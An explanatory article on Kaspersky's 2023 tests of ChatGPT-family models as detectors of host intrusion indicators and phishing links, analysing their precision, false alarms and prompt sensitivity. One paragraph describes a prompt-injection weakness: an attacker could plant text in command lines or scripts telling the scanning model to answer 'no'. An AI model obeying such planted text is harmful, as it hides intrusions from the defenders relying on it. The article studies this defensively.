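# Kaspersky's 2023 tests of ChatGPT as a detector of phishing links and intrusions

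## What defenders wanted to know about ChatGPT in early 2023

In 2023 the security company Kaspersky published two tests of OpenAI's language models as detectors of cyberattacks. The February test used a model to search data from a deliberately infected Windows computer for signs of intrusion, and the May test checked whether another model could tell phishing links from safe ones. Kaspersky, a Moscow company founded in 1997, sells antivirus software and security services. Both tests appeared on Securelist, where its researchers publish their findings.

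OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free chatbot on 30 November 2022, in what it called a research preview (OpenAI, 2022). ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and produces its answers one piece of text at a time. A prompt is the text the user gives the model, including any instructions about its role and the form of its answer.

ChatGPT appealed to defenders because it might save them labour. To build an ordinary detector, engineers gather thousands or millions of labelled examples, decide what to measure in them and set up machines to run the result. A chatbot needs only a one-sentence instruction in English. Specialists call this zero-shot use, meaning that the model gets no further training for the task and no worked examples in the prompt. In Securelist's *Can ChatGPT detect phishing links?*, the Kaspersky team began by asking whether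 a single LLM might make the company's multi-layered detection systems obsolete. The team, which builds such systems, did not expect that. It mainly wanted to learn how much security knowledge the model had absorbed from its training text, and whether that knowledge could help a human analyst.

### Which model answered

A program that checks thousands of items calls a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, instead of through a chat window. OpenAI changed what it offered through its API between the two tests.

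In February 2023, the newest general model on offer was text-davinci-003. OpenAI had released it on 28 November 2022, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, after training it on human graders' comparisons of model answers. ChatGPT was available only through OpenAI's web page until 1 March 2023, as The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) reported that day. Developers could then call gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described as the same model that ChatGPT used, at a tenth of the price of the company's existing GPT-3.5 models.

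Kaspersky's February article on Securelist, *IoC detection experiments with ChatGPT*, described ChatGPT as a chatbot powered by text-davinci-003. This was close but wrong. OpenAI had written only that it fine-tuned ChatGPT from "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series", which included text-davinci-003. Others were confused too. Two weeks before Kaspersky's article, Machida (2023) asked on Microsoft's developer forum whether text-davinci-003 belonged to GPT-3 and was a separate model from ChatGPT. In its March announcement, OpenAI treated ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 as separate products, though similar enough that early testers moved from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo with small changes to their prompts.

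The February scanner had no official way to call ChatGPT, so its results are best read as results for text-davinci-003. In May, Kaspersky said that gpt-3.5-turbo was the model behind ChatGPT, which agrees with OpenAI's statement. But Kaspersky did not give the version, and the name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to whichever version OpenAI recommended at the time, with a new one due in April. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024, so nobody can now repeat the February test on the same model.

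### How a language model arrives at a verdict

An LLM reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token accordingly, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

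Suppose that the next token must be "yes" or "no", and that at a temperature (T) of 1 the probabilities are 70% and 30%. A user who asks the same question ten times will get "no" about three times. At T = 0.5 the probability of "yes" rises to 84%, and at T = 2 it falls to 60%. As T approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches 100%. The same question can therefore get opposite verdicts, most often when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

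Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation, though small numerical differences between runs can still change an answer. According to Securelist, a zero setting also usually makes the output worse, such as by repeating a phrase. That matters for an essay but probably much less for a one-word verdict. Rewording the prompt can change the answer even at temperature zero, because it changes the probabilities themselves. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that answers could vary both when the same prompt was repeated and when it was reworded.

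Nothing in this procedure checks the text against the facts, so a language model can hallucinate, which means presenting as fact a statement that is false or has no basis in what the model was given. A model can also handle only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. *Security Code Review With ChatGPT* (Anley, 2023) gives ChatGPT's limit in February 2023 as 4,096 tokens for prompt and answer together. A web address fits easily within that limit, but a computer's event logs have to be split up first.

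### Links, traces and records

A phishing link is a web address for a page that poses as a trusted person or organization to steal passwords, payment details or other data. Kaspersky's example has a domain that begins with "caseld-10" and ends in ".info", followed by a path containing "Office365", "0fflce3.6.5" and "login.php". The domain determines whose server the link reaches, and whoever controls it can write anything after the slash. The mention of Office365 is therefore no evidence that the page belongs to Microsoft, which has no reason to put its login page on such a domain. A person who knows Microsoft's products sees this immediately, so the task looked suitable for a model trained on much of the web.

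An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a trace suggesting that someone has broken into a computer. Examples include known malicious domains, suspicious command lines, and the hashes of malware such as the WannaCry ransomware. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. For practical purposes it identifies only that file, so a match with a known malicious hash is strong evidence, but the match fails if even one byte of the file changes.

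Host data are records from one computer: its running processes, installed services, event logs and programs that start automatically. When someone installs a service, which is a program that runs in the background, Windows records it in its log as event 7045. Almost all such entries are harmless, and an investigator's work is mostly finding the few that are not.

### Counting hits and false alarms

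Compare a detector's verdicts with the truth and four counts result. True positives (TP) are malicious items that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. Three rates follow:

- Detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)
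- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision answers the question that an analyst facing an alarm actually has: how likely is it that this one is real? Unlike the other two rates, it depends directly on how common malicious items are. If D is the detection rate, F the false positive rate and p the malicious share of all items, then

precision = D × p / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

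Maneriker, Stokes and colleagues (2021) found in *URLTran* that roughly one link in 50,000 in Microsoft's browsing data from the summer of 2019 was phishing. At that rate, 50 million links would include 1,000 phishing links. A detector with a detection rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 0.4% would catch 850 of them and wrongly flag about 200,000 harmless links. Its precision, the share of flagged links that are phishing, would be 0.4%. On a test set split evenly between phishing and safe links, the same detector would have a precision of 99.5%. A browser maker faces something like the rate in Microsoft's data, but phishing is much more common among the links an analyst checks after users have reported them as suspicious.

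Most trained detectors give each item a score and flag everything at or above a threshold chosen by their operators. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious items but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) at each threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and better detectors have curves closer to the top left corner. Maneriker and colleagues explain that a browser maker sets the false positive rate it wants, then looks for a model that catches more malicious items at that rate. A chatbot that answers only "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust, so it gives only one point on the chart.

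### Sorting links by their text alone

Browsers handle so many pages that a phishing check has to be very fast, and reading the address is quicker than fetching and analysing the page. Researchers had therefore built trained classifiers that use only the link's text. These are machine-learning models trained on many labelled examples to do one sorting task. Kaspersky compared its May result with two of them.

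*URLNet* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2018) uses convolutional neural networks, which slide small pattern-matching filters along their input. One branch represents each of a link's first 200 characters as a list of 32 numbers, which training adjusts, and runs filters over stretches of three to six characters. A second branch does the same with words, which it separates at slashes, dots and other special characters. Over 90% of the distinct words in a million links appeared only once, so URLNet also builds a representation of each word from its letters, which lets it get some information from words absent from the training data. The last layers combine the two branches into a single score.

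The links came from VirusTotal, a service that checks addresses against 64 blocklists. Le and colleagues labelled a link malicious if it was on at least five lists and safe if it was on none. They discarded links on one to four lists, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. They trained the model on 5 million links and tested it on 10 million later ones, about 6% of them malicious. The malicious label covered every kind of harmful link, including phishing.

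| False positive rate | URLNet's detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 71.60% |
| 0.1% | 82.48% |
| 1% | 90.84% |
| 10% | 98.58% |

Kaspersky cites a detection rate of about 85% for URLNet, with about 0.4% false positives. The URLNet paper's tables don't include this result, but it fits between the detection rates they list at 0.1% and 1% false positives. Kaspersky reprinted the paper's ROC curve and presumably read the figures off it.

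URLTran, the newer system, uses a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies ChatGPT. It first cuts a link into fragments. For example, "bankofamerica" becomes "bank", "of", "ame" and "rica", and the fragment "bank" connects the address with those of other banks. The best version started from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on ordinary text. Maneriker and colleagues trained it further on about a million labelled links from Microsoft's browsers, then tested it on 1.78 million others, of which 8,742 were phishing. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, URLTran caught 86.80% of the phishing links, compared with 71.20% for URLNet retrained on the same data. URLTran took about a third of a millisecond to classify each link.

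Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless on data like these. A detector that flagged nothing would have scored 99.51% on that test set, slightly above URLNet's 99.45%. Even with URLTran, only about 15% of alarms would be real at the natural frequency of phishing, one link in 50,000. URLTran also detected far fewer phishing links when the researchers replaced a letter in a domain with a lookalike from another alphabet, or put hyphens between the domain's words. Detection recovered only after they added such tricks to the training data.

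These rates are a demanding and slightly unfair standard for a chatbot. Both classifiers learned from labelled links drawn from the same source as their test links, an advantage that a zero-shot model does not have. Kaspersky's collection of links also differed from those used for either classifier, so only large gaps between its figures and the published ones mean much.

### Earlier trials and OpenAI's caution

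Other security firms had already tried ChatGPT on related tasks. In *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Incident Response*, posted on 15 December 2022, Cado Security's staff gave ChatGPT the key events from a compromised Amazon cloud server and asked for a step-by-step account of the break-in, with event numbers. The answer was fluent, but four of its eight steps concerned a user named "hacker" who had played no part in the incident. The staff then submitted only a short summary of the findings and judged the new answer less informative but more accurate. The new answer also turned the summary's count of 13 events involving cron, the Linux task scheduler, into "event ID 13", an error the post does not mention.

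Chris Anley of the consultancy NCC Group tested ChatGPT on code review in the post of 9 February 2023 that also gave the token limit. He used a practice program with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a web server, and tried progressively safer versions of the code. ChatGPT found the flaw in the least safe version, but also reported a problem that the code did not support. It gave a useful review of the next version. For the version with the flaw removed, it listed four vulnerabilities that did not exist. The prompt had asked it to describe "the security vulnerabilities", which presupposes that there are some, but ChatGPT gave the same kind of false alarm on a three-line example when Anley asked about "any" vulnerabilities. When he instead asked it to compare the flawed and safe versions, it correctly described the safe one's protections.

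Anley advised against using ChatGPT for security code review at all, partly because it would mean sending clients' code to a third party. Cado had the same concern about incident data. Anley also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called it "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". Both trials drew on only a handful of answers, and neither firm calculated detection or false positive rates.

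OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, said that GPT-4 might speed up work such as going through audit logs or summarising data from a cyberattack. It also warned of "significant limitations for cybersecurity operations", which it put down to hallucination and the limited context window. The passage gave no error rates for detecting attacks, and most of the testing behind it concerned attackers' work, such as exploiting software flaws and drafting deceptive emails. Kaspersky quoted the warning in May and assumed that both problems would be worse with gpt-3.5-turbo, the weaker model.

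## February 2023: searching an infected computer for signs of intrusion

Victor Sergeev, an incident response team lead at Kaspersky, ran the first test. His article appeared on 15 February 2023, according to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Subs In as Security Analyst, Hallucinates Only Occasionally*. Security companies publish a lot about the attackers they track, so Sergeev started by checking how much of this ChatGPT had learned.

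### Tools, hashes and domains

Sergeev first asked ChatGPT about two programs that attackers often use: Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows, and Fast Reverse Proxy, which opens a route to computers behind a firewall. He also tried the common trick of renaming such a tool to hide it. He called ChatGPT's output on these questions promising.

ChatGPT did worse on classic indicators of compromise. It failed to identify a WannaCry file from its hash, even though Kaspersky had published the hash in May 2017 among 14 samples in Securelist's *WannaCry ransomware used in widespread attacks all over the world*.

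Sergeev then tried domains used by several APT ("advanced persistent threat") groups, the industry's term for skilled attackers who stay inside a victim's network for a long time. ChatGPT could describe the groups, but it listed mostly the same legitimate sites when asked for their domains. It correctly called domains of the criminal group FIN7 malicious, explaining that the name was probably meant to pass for a legitimate domain. That explanation could apply to any lookalike name and requires no knowledge of FIN7. Sergeev reported no harmless domains for comparison, so the answer may show only that the model tends to call odd-looking names malicious.

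Sergeev found it hard to say why the model handled traces from a computer better than hashes and domains. He guessed that OpenAI might have filtered the training data, or that he should have worded the questions differently.

A simpler explanation is that a model can work out the meaning of the words and options in a command line, but can recognize a hash only if it has memorized that particular string. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models often give fluent but false answers about rare facts, which would fit the APT answers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) concludes that checking indicators accurately usually requires an outside database such as VirusTotal, and gives the example of a model that mistook the identifier of a software change for a malicious file's hash. Better wording may not help much with domains either. *Proactively Detecting Threats*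 (2026) put nearly the same question as Sergeev's to newer models, and they still did poorly on domains.

### How HuntWithChatGPT worked

Sergeev therefore concentrated on host data. He had ChatGPT write code to collect records from a Windows test computer and ask ChatGPT whether each one was an indicator of compromise. The code varied in usefulness, and he finished the program by hand, fixing small bugs, adding error handling and spreadsheet reports, and filtering the results to keep only records whose answer contained a "yes".

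The finished scanner, HuntWithChatGPT, is a module for PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. It can examine another computer over the network. It has separate commands for six kinds of record:

- running processes and their command lines
- service installations
- process creation events in the Windows Security log
- process creation events in the log of Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool
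- blocks of PowerShell code that Windows has logged
- autoruns, the programs that start automatically

A seventh command runs all six in turn.

Sending records one at a time kept each request within the model's context window, but the model never received two records together. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* advises investigators to think in "chains and timelines", because no event shows malicious activity by itself. An administrator and an intruder may run the same command, and often only the events before and after it show which of them ran it.

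For services, the scanner gave the model the service's name and launch command, asked whether they were an indicator of compromise, and added, "Think about it step by step." Sergeev had seen researchers on Twitter recommend the phrase as a way to make the model slow down and avoid cognitive bias. The phrase actually prompts the model to write out intermediate steps, which then influence the verdict.

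Some research supported the advice. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried a similar phrase on text-davinci-002, the predecessor of Sergeev's model. The phrase raised the older model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, but brought no gain on common-sense questions. They used a second prompt to extract the final answer, whereas Sergeev prompted for the reasoning and the answer together. He published no results without the phrase, so it is unknown whether it helped.

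The question about PowerShell code was broader, covering whether a script was "obfuscated or contains indicators of compromise". Obfuscated code has been deliberately made hard to read. Attackers obfuscate code to get past detection software, but some legitimate developers do it to protect their work, so a "yes" to this question is weaker evidence of an intrusion.

### The infected machine

Sergeev infected the test computer with Meterpreter and PowerShell Empire agents, which give an attacker remote control, and then imitated a few typical steps of an intrusion. Both agents come from well-known toolkits that security testers also use. They are widely described online, so the model's training data probably included them. An attacker's custom-made program would have been a harder test.

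The scanner found two malicious processes running. The signs it listed included an attempt to download a file from an external server and an option that tells PowerShell to bypass its usual security checks. It also flagged a service that appeared to disable logging, and a command that unloaded Sysmon's driver, which would stop Sysmon from recording. It detected an attempt to copy the memory of lsass, the Windows process that handles logins and holds users' credentials, and identified three obfuscation methods in the PowerShell logs.

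An analyst can check a verdict more quickly with such reasons than with a bare "yes", but the reasons varied in quality. For one service, the model wrote that the name and launch command "may be associated with some form of malware", which only restates the verdict.

Securelist also reports that ChatGPT missed the theft of credentials from the SAM, the database where Windows keeps password hashes for the computer's own accounts. ChatGPT also wrongly described lsass.exe, a normal Windows process, as a possible sign of malware.

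The table gives Sergeev's counts for each kind of record. The last column and the bottom row follow from them.

| Kind of record | Records | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | 137 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 (100%) |
| Service installations | 12 | 7 | 0 | 7/7 (100%) |
| Process creation events (Security log) | 1,033 | 36 | 15 | 21/36 (58%) |
| Process creation events (Sysmon) | 474 | 24 | 1 | 23/24 (96%) |
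| PowerShell script blocks | 509 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 (100%) |
| Autoruns | 1,412 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 (75%) |
| **Total** | **3,577** | **74** | **17** | **57/74 (77%)** |

### What the counts can support

Sergeev stressed how much reading the scanner saved. An analyst would have had to check only 74 records, about 2% of the 3,577, and 57 of the 74 were real signs of intrusion. That is a good result for a general-purpose model with no training in the task.

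The overall precision of 77% combines rows with very different results. Process creation events from the Security log account for 15 of the 17 false alarms, and outside that row 36 of the model's 38 flags were correct. Most of the other rows are too small to support firm conclusions. A detector that is right 70% of the time would still get seven out of seven about one time in twelve. The services were also an unusually easy case for precision, because at least seven of the 12 were malicious, so flagging all of them would have given a precision of at least 58%.

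The table's most serious gap is the lack of a column for missed attacks, without which nobody can calculate a detection rate. The scanner caught 57 malicious records, which would be a rate of about 90% if it missed six others and 50% if it missed another 57. The overlooked SAM theft shows only that the rate was below 100%. Sergeev carried out the attacks himself, so he could in principle have listed the records they left and counted how many the scanner found.

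A scanner with high precision can still miss many signs of intrusion. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), which did count misses in logs of malware run in isolation, found that three newer LLMs recovered only 25% to 31% of the labelled indicators, even though their precision for files averaged 80%. Without a count of misses, it is also hard to judge how useful the saving in reading time is, because an analyst who reads only the flagged records will not see what the scanner missed.

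Some of the 57 correct flags may be duplicates. Windows writes event 4688 to the Security log every time a process starts, as Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created. (Windows 10)* explains, and Sysmon's event 1 records the same thing. EventSentry's *Event ID 1* suggests that people who already collect event 4688 may not need Sysmon's event 1. The rows for these two events contain 44 of the 57 correct flags. If the smaller set of flags in each column only repeated events in the larger one, 36 correct flags and 16 false alarms would remain, for a precision of 69%. The true overlap is unknown. A single action by an attacker can also start several processes, so even 36 separate records would not mean 36 separate attacks.

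If the two logs record the same kind of event, it is odd that 42% of the flags were wrong in one and 4% in the other. The logs may have covered different periods or different selections of processes. Or the Security log may have given the model less information, because Windows leaves the command-line field of event 4688 empty by default. A model given only a program's name might well flag lsass.exe. Sergeev did not say how he had configured the log, so this is only a guess.

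Chance may also have affected Sergeev's counts. *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation* (2023) reports that ChatGPT gave different answers to identical prompts asking it to find unusual processes on Linux computers. Sergeev published one set of counts and no repeat scan to show how much the counts would vary.

The article says that the scanner correctly identified two malicious processes "out of 137 benign processes", but the table lists 137 running processes in all, so at most 135 were benign. The error hardly changes the result, though Dark Reading repeated the incorrect figure.

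### From a fresh test machine to a working one

Sergeev ran the test on a fresh computer outside production, and warned that computers in production would probably cause more false alarms. Computers in daily use accumulate software updaters, remote-support tools and administrators' scripts, many of which do things that look suspicious. They also contain far more harmless records for every malicious one, which lowers precision.

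The table allows an estimate of the false-positive rate. At most 3,520 of the records were harmless, and the model wrongly flagged 17 of them, or about one in 200. This estimate would barely change if a moderate number of the 3,520 were attacks the model missed.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. At the scanner's false positive rate, continuous monitoring of this network would produce about 4,800 false alarms a day and at most 20 true ones, so precision would fall to about 0.4%. Axelsson calculated that a detector in this setting needs a false positive rate of around one in 100,000 for most of its alarms to be real.

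That comparison is harsh on HuntWithChatGPT, which Sergeev built as a proof of concept for scanning individual machines. Incident responders usually have some reason to suspect the computer they are examining, and on an infected machine a larger share of the records is malicious. The 77% might hold reasonably well there, but it would not hold in a routine sweep of a whole company's computers.

### Cost and confidential data

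Sergeev estimated that scanning one computer would cost $15 to $25 in OpenAI fees, and conceded that this might not be cost-effective. Each scan of 1,000 computers would cost a company $15,000 to $25,000. If the estimate applies to the test machine, the cost is about half a cent per record.

Price was no longer much of an objection by March, when switching to gpt-3.5-turbo, at a tenth of the price, would have cut the cost of the same scan to between $1.50 and $2.50. Sergeev wrote the article too early to test whether the cheaper model would have done the job equally well.

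Sergeev warned users that the scripts send data to OpenAI, some of it sensitive, and told them to consult the system's owner first. Command lines and scripts can contain file names, internal server addresses and sometimes passwords. Two weeks after Sergeev's article, when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, it announced that it would no longer use data sent through its API to improve its services unless the customer agreed, and that it would keep such data for 30 days by default. The new terms did not remove the privacy problem, because the data still went to another company.

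The scanner has another weakness, which the February article does not discuss. It pastes service names, command lines and scripts directly into its prompt, and on a compromised computer an attacker may have written any of them. The attacker could therefore include a sentence telling the model to answer "no". Kaspersky described this kind of attack, prompt injection, in its review of 2023, Securelist's *Story of the year*, as a general danger for programs that feed outside text to a language model.

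### The uses Kaspersky proposed

Sergeev suggested four uses for such a tool. The first was to check computers for signs of intrusion at companies that do not yet have well-developed endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that continuously monitors computers for attacks. This use is the closest to his test, but it is also where misses would do the most harm, because no other detector would catch them.

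The second was to run the model alongside an existing set of detection rules and look for attacks that the people who wrote the rules had forgotten or never known about. This suits an unreliable detector better, because the rules keep working whatever the model overlooks, and a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check.

He also proposed using the model to spot obfuscated code, based on a single flagged item among 509 PowerShell blocks. Finally, he suggested giving the model malware files and asking whether a new one resembled the others. He had not tried this, and most programs would have been far too long for the model's context window.

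Sergeev thought better questions and different model settings might improve the results, even for hashes and domains. But he told readers to expect false alarms and misses from ChatGPT, which he called "just another statistical neural network prone to producing unexpected results".

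## May 2023: telling phishing links from safe ones

The February test could not produce a detection rate because nobody counted the attacks the model missed. Vladislav Tushkanov, a lead data scientist at Kaspersky, could calculate one in May because every link in his test was already labeled as phishing or safe. He chose to test links partly because of a rule of thumb in machine learning that if a person can do a task instantly, a machine can probably learn it.

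### Collecting the links

Tushkanov first gave ChatGPT's web interface the fake Office365 link and asked whether it was a phishing attempt, and why. ChatGPT answered that it probably was and listed five reasons. Four were sensible, including the unfamiliar domain and the misspelling "0fflce". The fifth was that the address ended in ".php", as the addresses of many harmless pages do. Securelist calls the explanation "worthy of a junior analyst".

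For the main test he used gpt-3.5-turbo through the API because it was fast and cheap. He gathered a few thousand links that Kaspersky's detection technologies had classed as phishing and added a few thousand safe ones. Collecting about 6,000 verdicts took two nights, probably because so many people were using ChatGPT at the time. After he removed errors and refusals, 5,265 links remained, of which 2,322 were phishing and 2,943 were safe.

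That leaves roughly 700 verdicts missing. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's answers, or about 30, had formatting that Tushkanov could not repair automatically or contained text such as a statement that it could not browse the web. He does not explain the rest in the article. "About 6,000" may be a loose figure, or he may have kept only the links that got a usable answer to both of the prompts he tried. The loss matters only if the missing links differed from the others. If the model failed to give a usable answer more often on difficult links, the published rates make it look better than it was.

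The test counted links as phishing if Kaspersky's own products had flagged them, so the detection rate measures how often ChatGPT's verdict matched theirs. The test included no phishing links that those products had missed and therefore could not show whether ChatGPT would catch any of them, which is what a company would most want from an additional detector. Tushkanov was also testing for "overtly malicious links", so the set may have contained few subtle ones.

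The article does not give the source of the safe links, and false positive rates depend heavily on it. Researchers often take safe links from lists of popular sites. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) warns that such lists contain only home pages, whereas phishing feeds give complete addresses, so a detector can score well just by flagging long links. To avoid this, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues took most of the safe links in *PhreshPhish* (2025) from the browsing records of over six million people and from search results for heavily imitated brands. Maneriker and colleagues used only links that analysts or thorough automated checks had confirmed as safe. Ordinary browsing would probably cause even more false alarms than Kaspersky's test did if the test used home pages, and fewer if it used links that had once looked suspicious.

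### The phishing prompt and the safety prompt

Tushkanov compared two prompts that differed in almost every part. In both, he asked for the answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily.

| | Phishing prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role given to the model | "CyberGPT, a guru cyber security assistant AI" | "a helpful internet security assistant chatbot" |
| Question | "Does this link lead to a phish website?" | "Is this link safe to visit?" |
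| Meaning of "yes" | The link is phishing | The link is safe |
| Also requested | A detailed explanation and the company possibly targeted | Confidence, from 0 to 1, that the link is safe |
| Detection rate | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| False positive rate | 23.2% | 64.3% |

He tried the phishing prompt first and called its false positive rate unacceptable. He suspected that the wording had made the model too quick to flag links, so he wrote the safety prompt to reduce false positives. The new prompt dropped the security guru and no longer asked for a target, but it produced almost three times as many false positives as the first.

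Kaspersky published a table of how the verdicts on the 2,943 safe links changed between the prompts. With totals added, it reads:

| Verdict with phishing prompt | Safety prompt: safe | Safety prompt: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not phishing | 1,049 | 1,210 | 2,259 |
| Phishing | 2 | 682 | 684 |
| **Total** | **1,051** | **1,892** | **2,943** |

The phishing prompt wrongly flagged 684 of the 2,943 safe links, a false positive rate of 23.2%, and the safety prompt wrongly flagged 1,892 (64.3%). The safety prompt caught only about 150 more phishing links than the phishing prompt, while raising about 1,200 more false alarms.

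In the same table, the safety prompt flagged all but two of the 684 safe links that the phishing prompt flagged, an overlap that the article does not discuss. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the safety prompt would have flagged about 440 of them. The model apparently treated much the same links as suspicious both times, but flagged many more with the safety prompt. In that respect, changing the prompt worked like lowering the threshold of a trained classifier, except that Tushkanov could not predict whether a new prompt would raise or lower the threshold.

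He concluded that human reasoning about a prompt is a poor way to predict how a model will respond to it. He tentatively attributed the result to "safe" being a vaguer idea than "phish". That is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it, because the role, the question and the extra requests all changed together. The reversed meaning of "yes" may also have mattered. A model that tends to answer "no" would flag fewer links with the phishing prompt and more with the safety prompt, which is the pattern he found. Asking "Is this link dangerous?" with everything else unchanged would have been an easy way to check.

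Some later evidence suggests that asking a model whether something is suspicious need not cause false alarms. Heiding et al. (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, tested newer models on emails. The models detected phishing much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its intention, and their false positive rates did not rise.

### What the rates would mean in use

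About 75% of the links that the phishing prompt flagged in Kaspersky's test were phishing, but so were 44% of all the links in the test. If a company instead checked 100,000 links, of which 100 were phishing, the phishing prompt would catch 87 of them and wrongly flag about 23,200 safe links. Only about one in 270 flagged links would be phishing. The safety prompt would catch 94 and wrongly flag about 64,200.

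At the rates Kaspersky quoted, URLNet, the trained link classifier, would catch 85 phishing links and wrongly flag about 400 safe ones, so about one alarm in six would be real. The phishing prompt's false positive rate was nearly 60 times as high as URLNet's, for almost the same detection rate. The two were tested on different sets of links, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.

One phishing link in 1,000 is a high estimate for ordinary browsing. Maneriker and colleagues found a frequency of about two in 100,000 in Microsoft's data. Dalton and colleagues used phishing shares from 0.05% to 5% in their benchmarks to represent realistic conditions. Even at 5%, only about one in six of the phishing prompt's alarms would be correct. The false-alarm rate would be tolerable only for links that people already had good reason to suspect. If half of those links were phishing, 79% of the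 alarms would be correct.

Newer models also perform poorly when phishing is rare. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested GPT-4o on datasets in which 1% of links were phishing. Their figures imply that about nine in ten of the links it flagged were safe.

### Stated confidence and changing verdicts

The safety prompt asked for a confidence figure, which an operator could in principle use to set a threshold, for example by blocking only links that the model rated below 0.2 for safety. Tushkanov used the figures to draw a ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false positive rate. He said the curve "looks alright", so the figures carried some information. But the safety prompt did not do better than the phishing prompt at any threshold.

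He also noticed that the model preferred round numbers such as 90%, much as people do. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found the same habit in several models, including gpt-3.5-turbo. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy was much lower. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six recent models still had the habit. When asked for confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, each model gave one of its three most common numbers in 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 most often, and was right on only 79% of those questions.

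A detector that uses only a few values offers only a few possible thresholds, so a browser maker that wanted a false positive rate of 0.01% would be unlikely to find a suitable one. The wording of Kaspersky's request may have added to the difficulty. Kaspersky asked for the probability that the link was safe, but after answering "no", the model could easily have given 0.9 as the probability that "no" was correct. Kaspersky did not report how often the verdict and the figure conflicted.

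Tushkanov also tested whether the model gave the same verdict twice. He picked 100 phishing and 100 safe links at random and ran each one twice with a shorter version of the safety prompt that left out the confidence figure. Nine of the 200 verdicts (4.5%) changed, seven of them on safe links. Of the nine, seven reversed and two went from "no" to "unknown".

The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 2% to 8%. The model answered "no" 150 times in the first run and 149 times in the second, so the changes largely cancelled out. Randomness therefore probably had little effect on the overall rates in the main test, although a user who checked the same link again the next day might get a different answer. Tushkanov did not repeat the phishing prompt, so it is unknown how much the answers to it would vary.

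Lowering the temperature would have made the verdicts more consistent, probably without making them less accurate. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) reports that newer models were less accurate at naming the company a phishing site was imitating when the temperature was higher.

### Naming the impersonated company

Tushkanov was most impressed by the model's ability to name the company that a link was imitating. It named one in more than half of cases, after light tidying of the names, such as merging "Apple" with "iCloud" and removing "LLC". The companies included Facebook, Amazon, delivery services and banks from Australia to Russia.

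Some of the examples required knowledge of the brands being imitated. The model recognized a misspelled version of "steamcommunity.com" as an imitation of the gaming platform Steam. It connected "BOfA", deep in the path of an unrelated site, with Bank of America. It also identified Microsoft as the target of the Office365 link, though it mistook "3.6.5", an imitation of "365", for a suspiciously old version number.

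"More than half" is hard to interpret as a score because many links do not refer to any company, so even a perfect analyst would score below 100%. Kaspersky did not report how often the names were correct, or which companies the model named for safe links.

Still, a correct brand name could be more useful than the model's verdict. Dalton and colleagues explain that one family of phishing detectors identifies the brand a page imitates, then compares the page's address with the brand's real ones. If the model answers "Steam" and the domain is not on a list of Steam's domains, an ordinary program can flag the link. However, someone has to maintain these lists, and the method fails for companies without one.

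### Explanations written after the verdict

The phishing prompt required the verdict first, then the explanation, then the company. A language model writes its answer in order, so the explanation could not have influenced the "yes" or "no" that came before it. Sergeev had taken the opposite approach in February, when he told the model to think step by step.

Whether a model reasons before or after answering can make a large difference. In an experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), models that reasoned only after answering did about as well as models that did not reason at all. But asking for an explanation can still affect the verdict, because the request comes before it. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 newer models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This improved results in 85% of the 117 combinations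 of model and benchmark they tried, with the largest gains in competition mathematics. Asking ChatGPT for reasons may therefore have improved its verdicts on phishing links, even though the reasons came too late to affect them.

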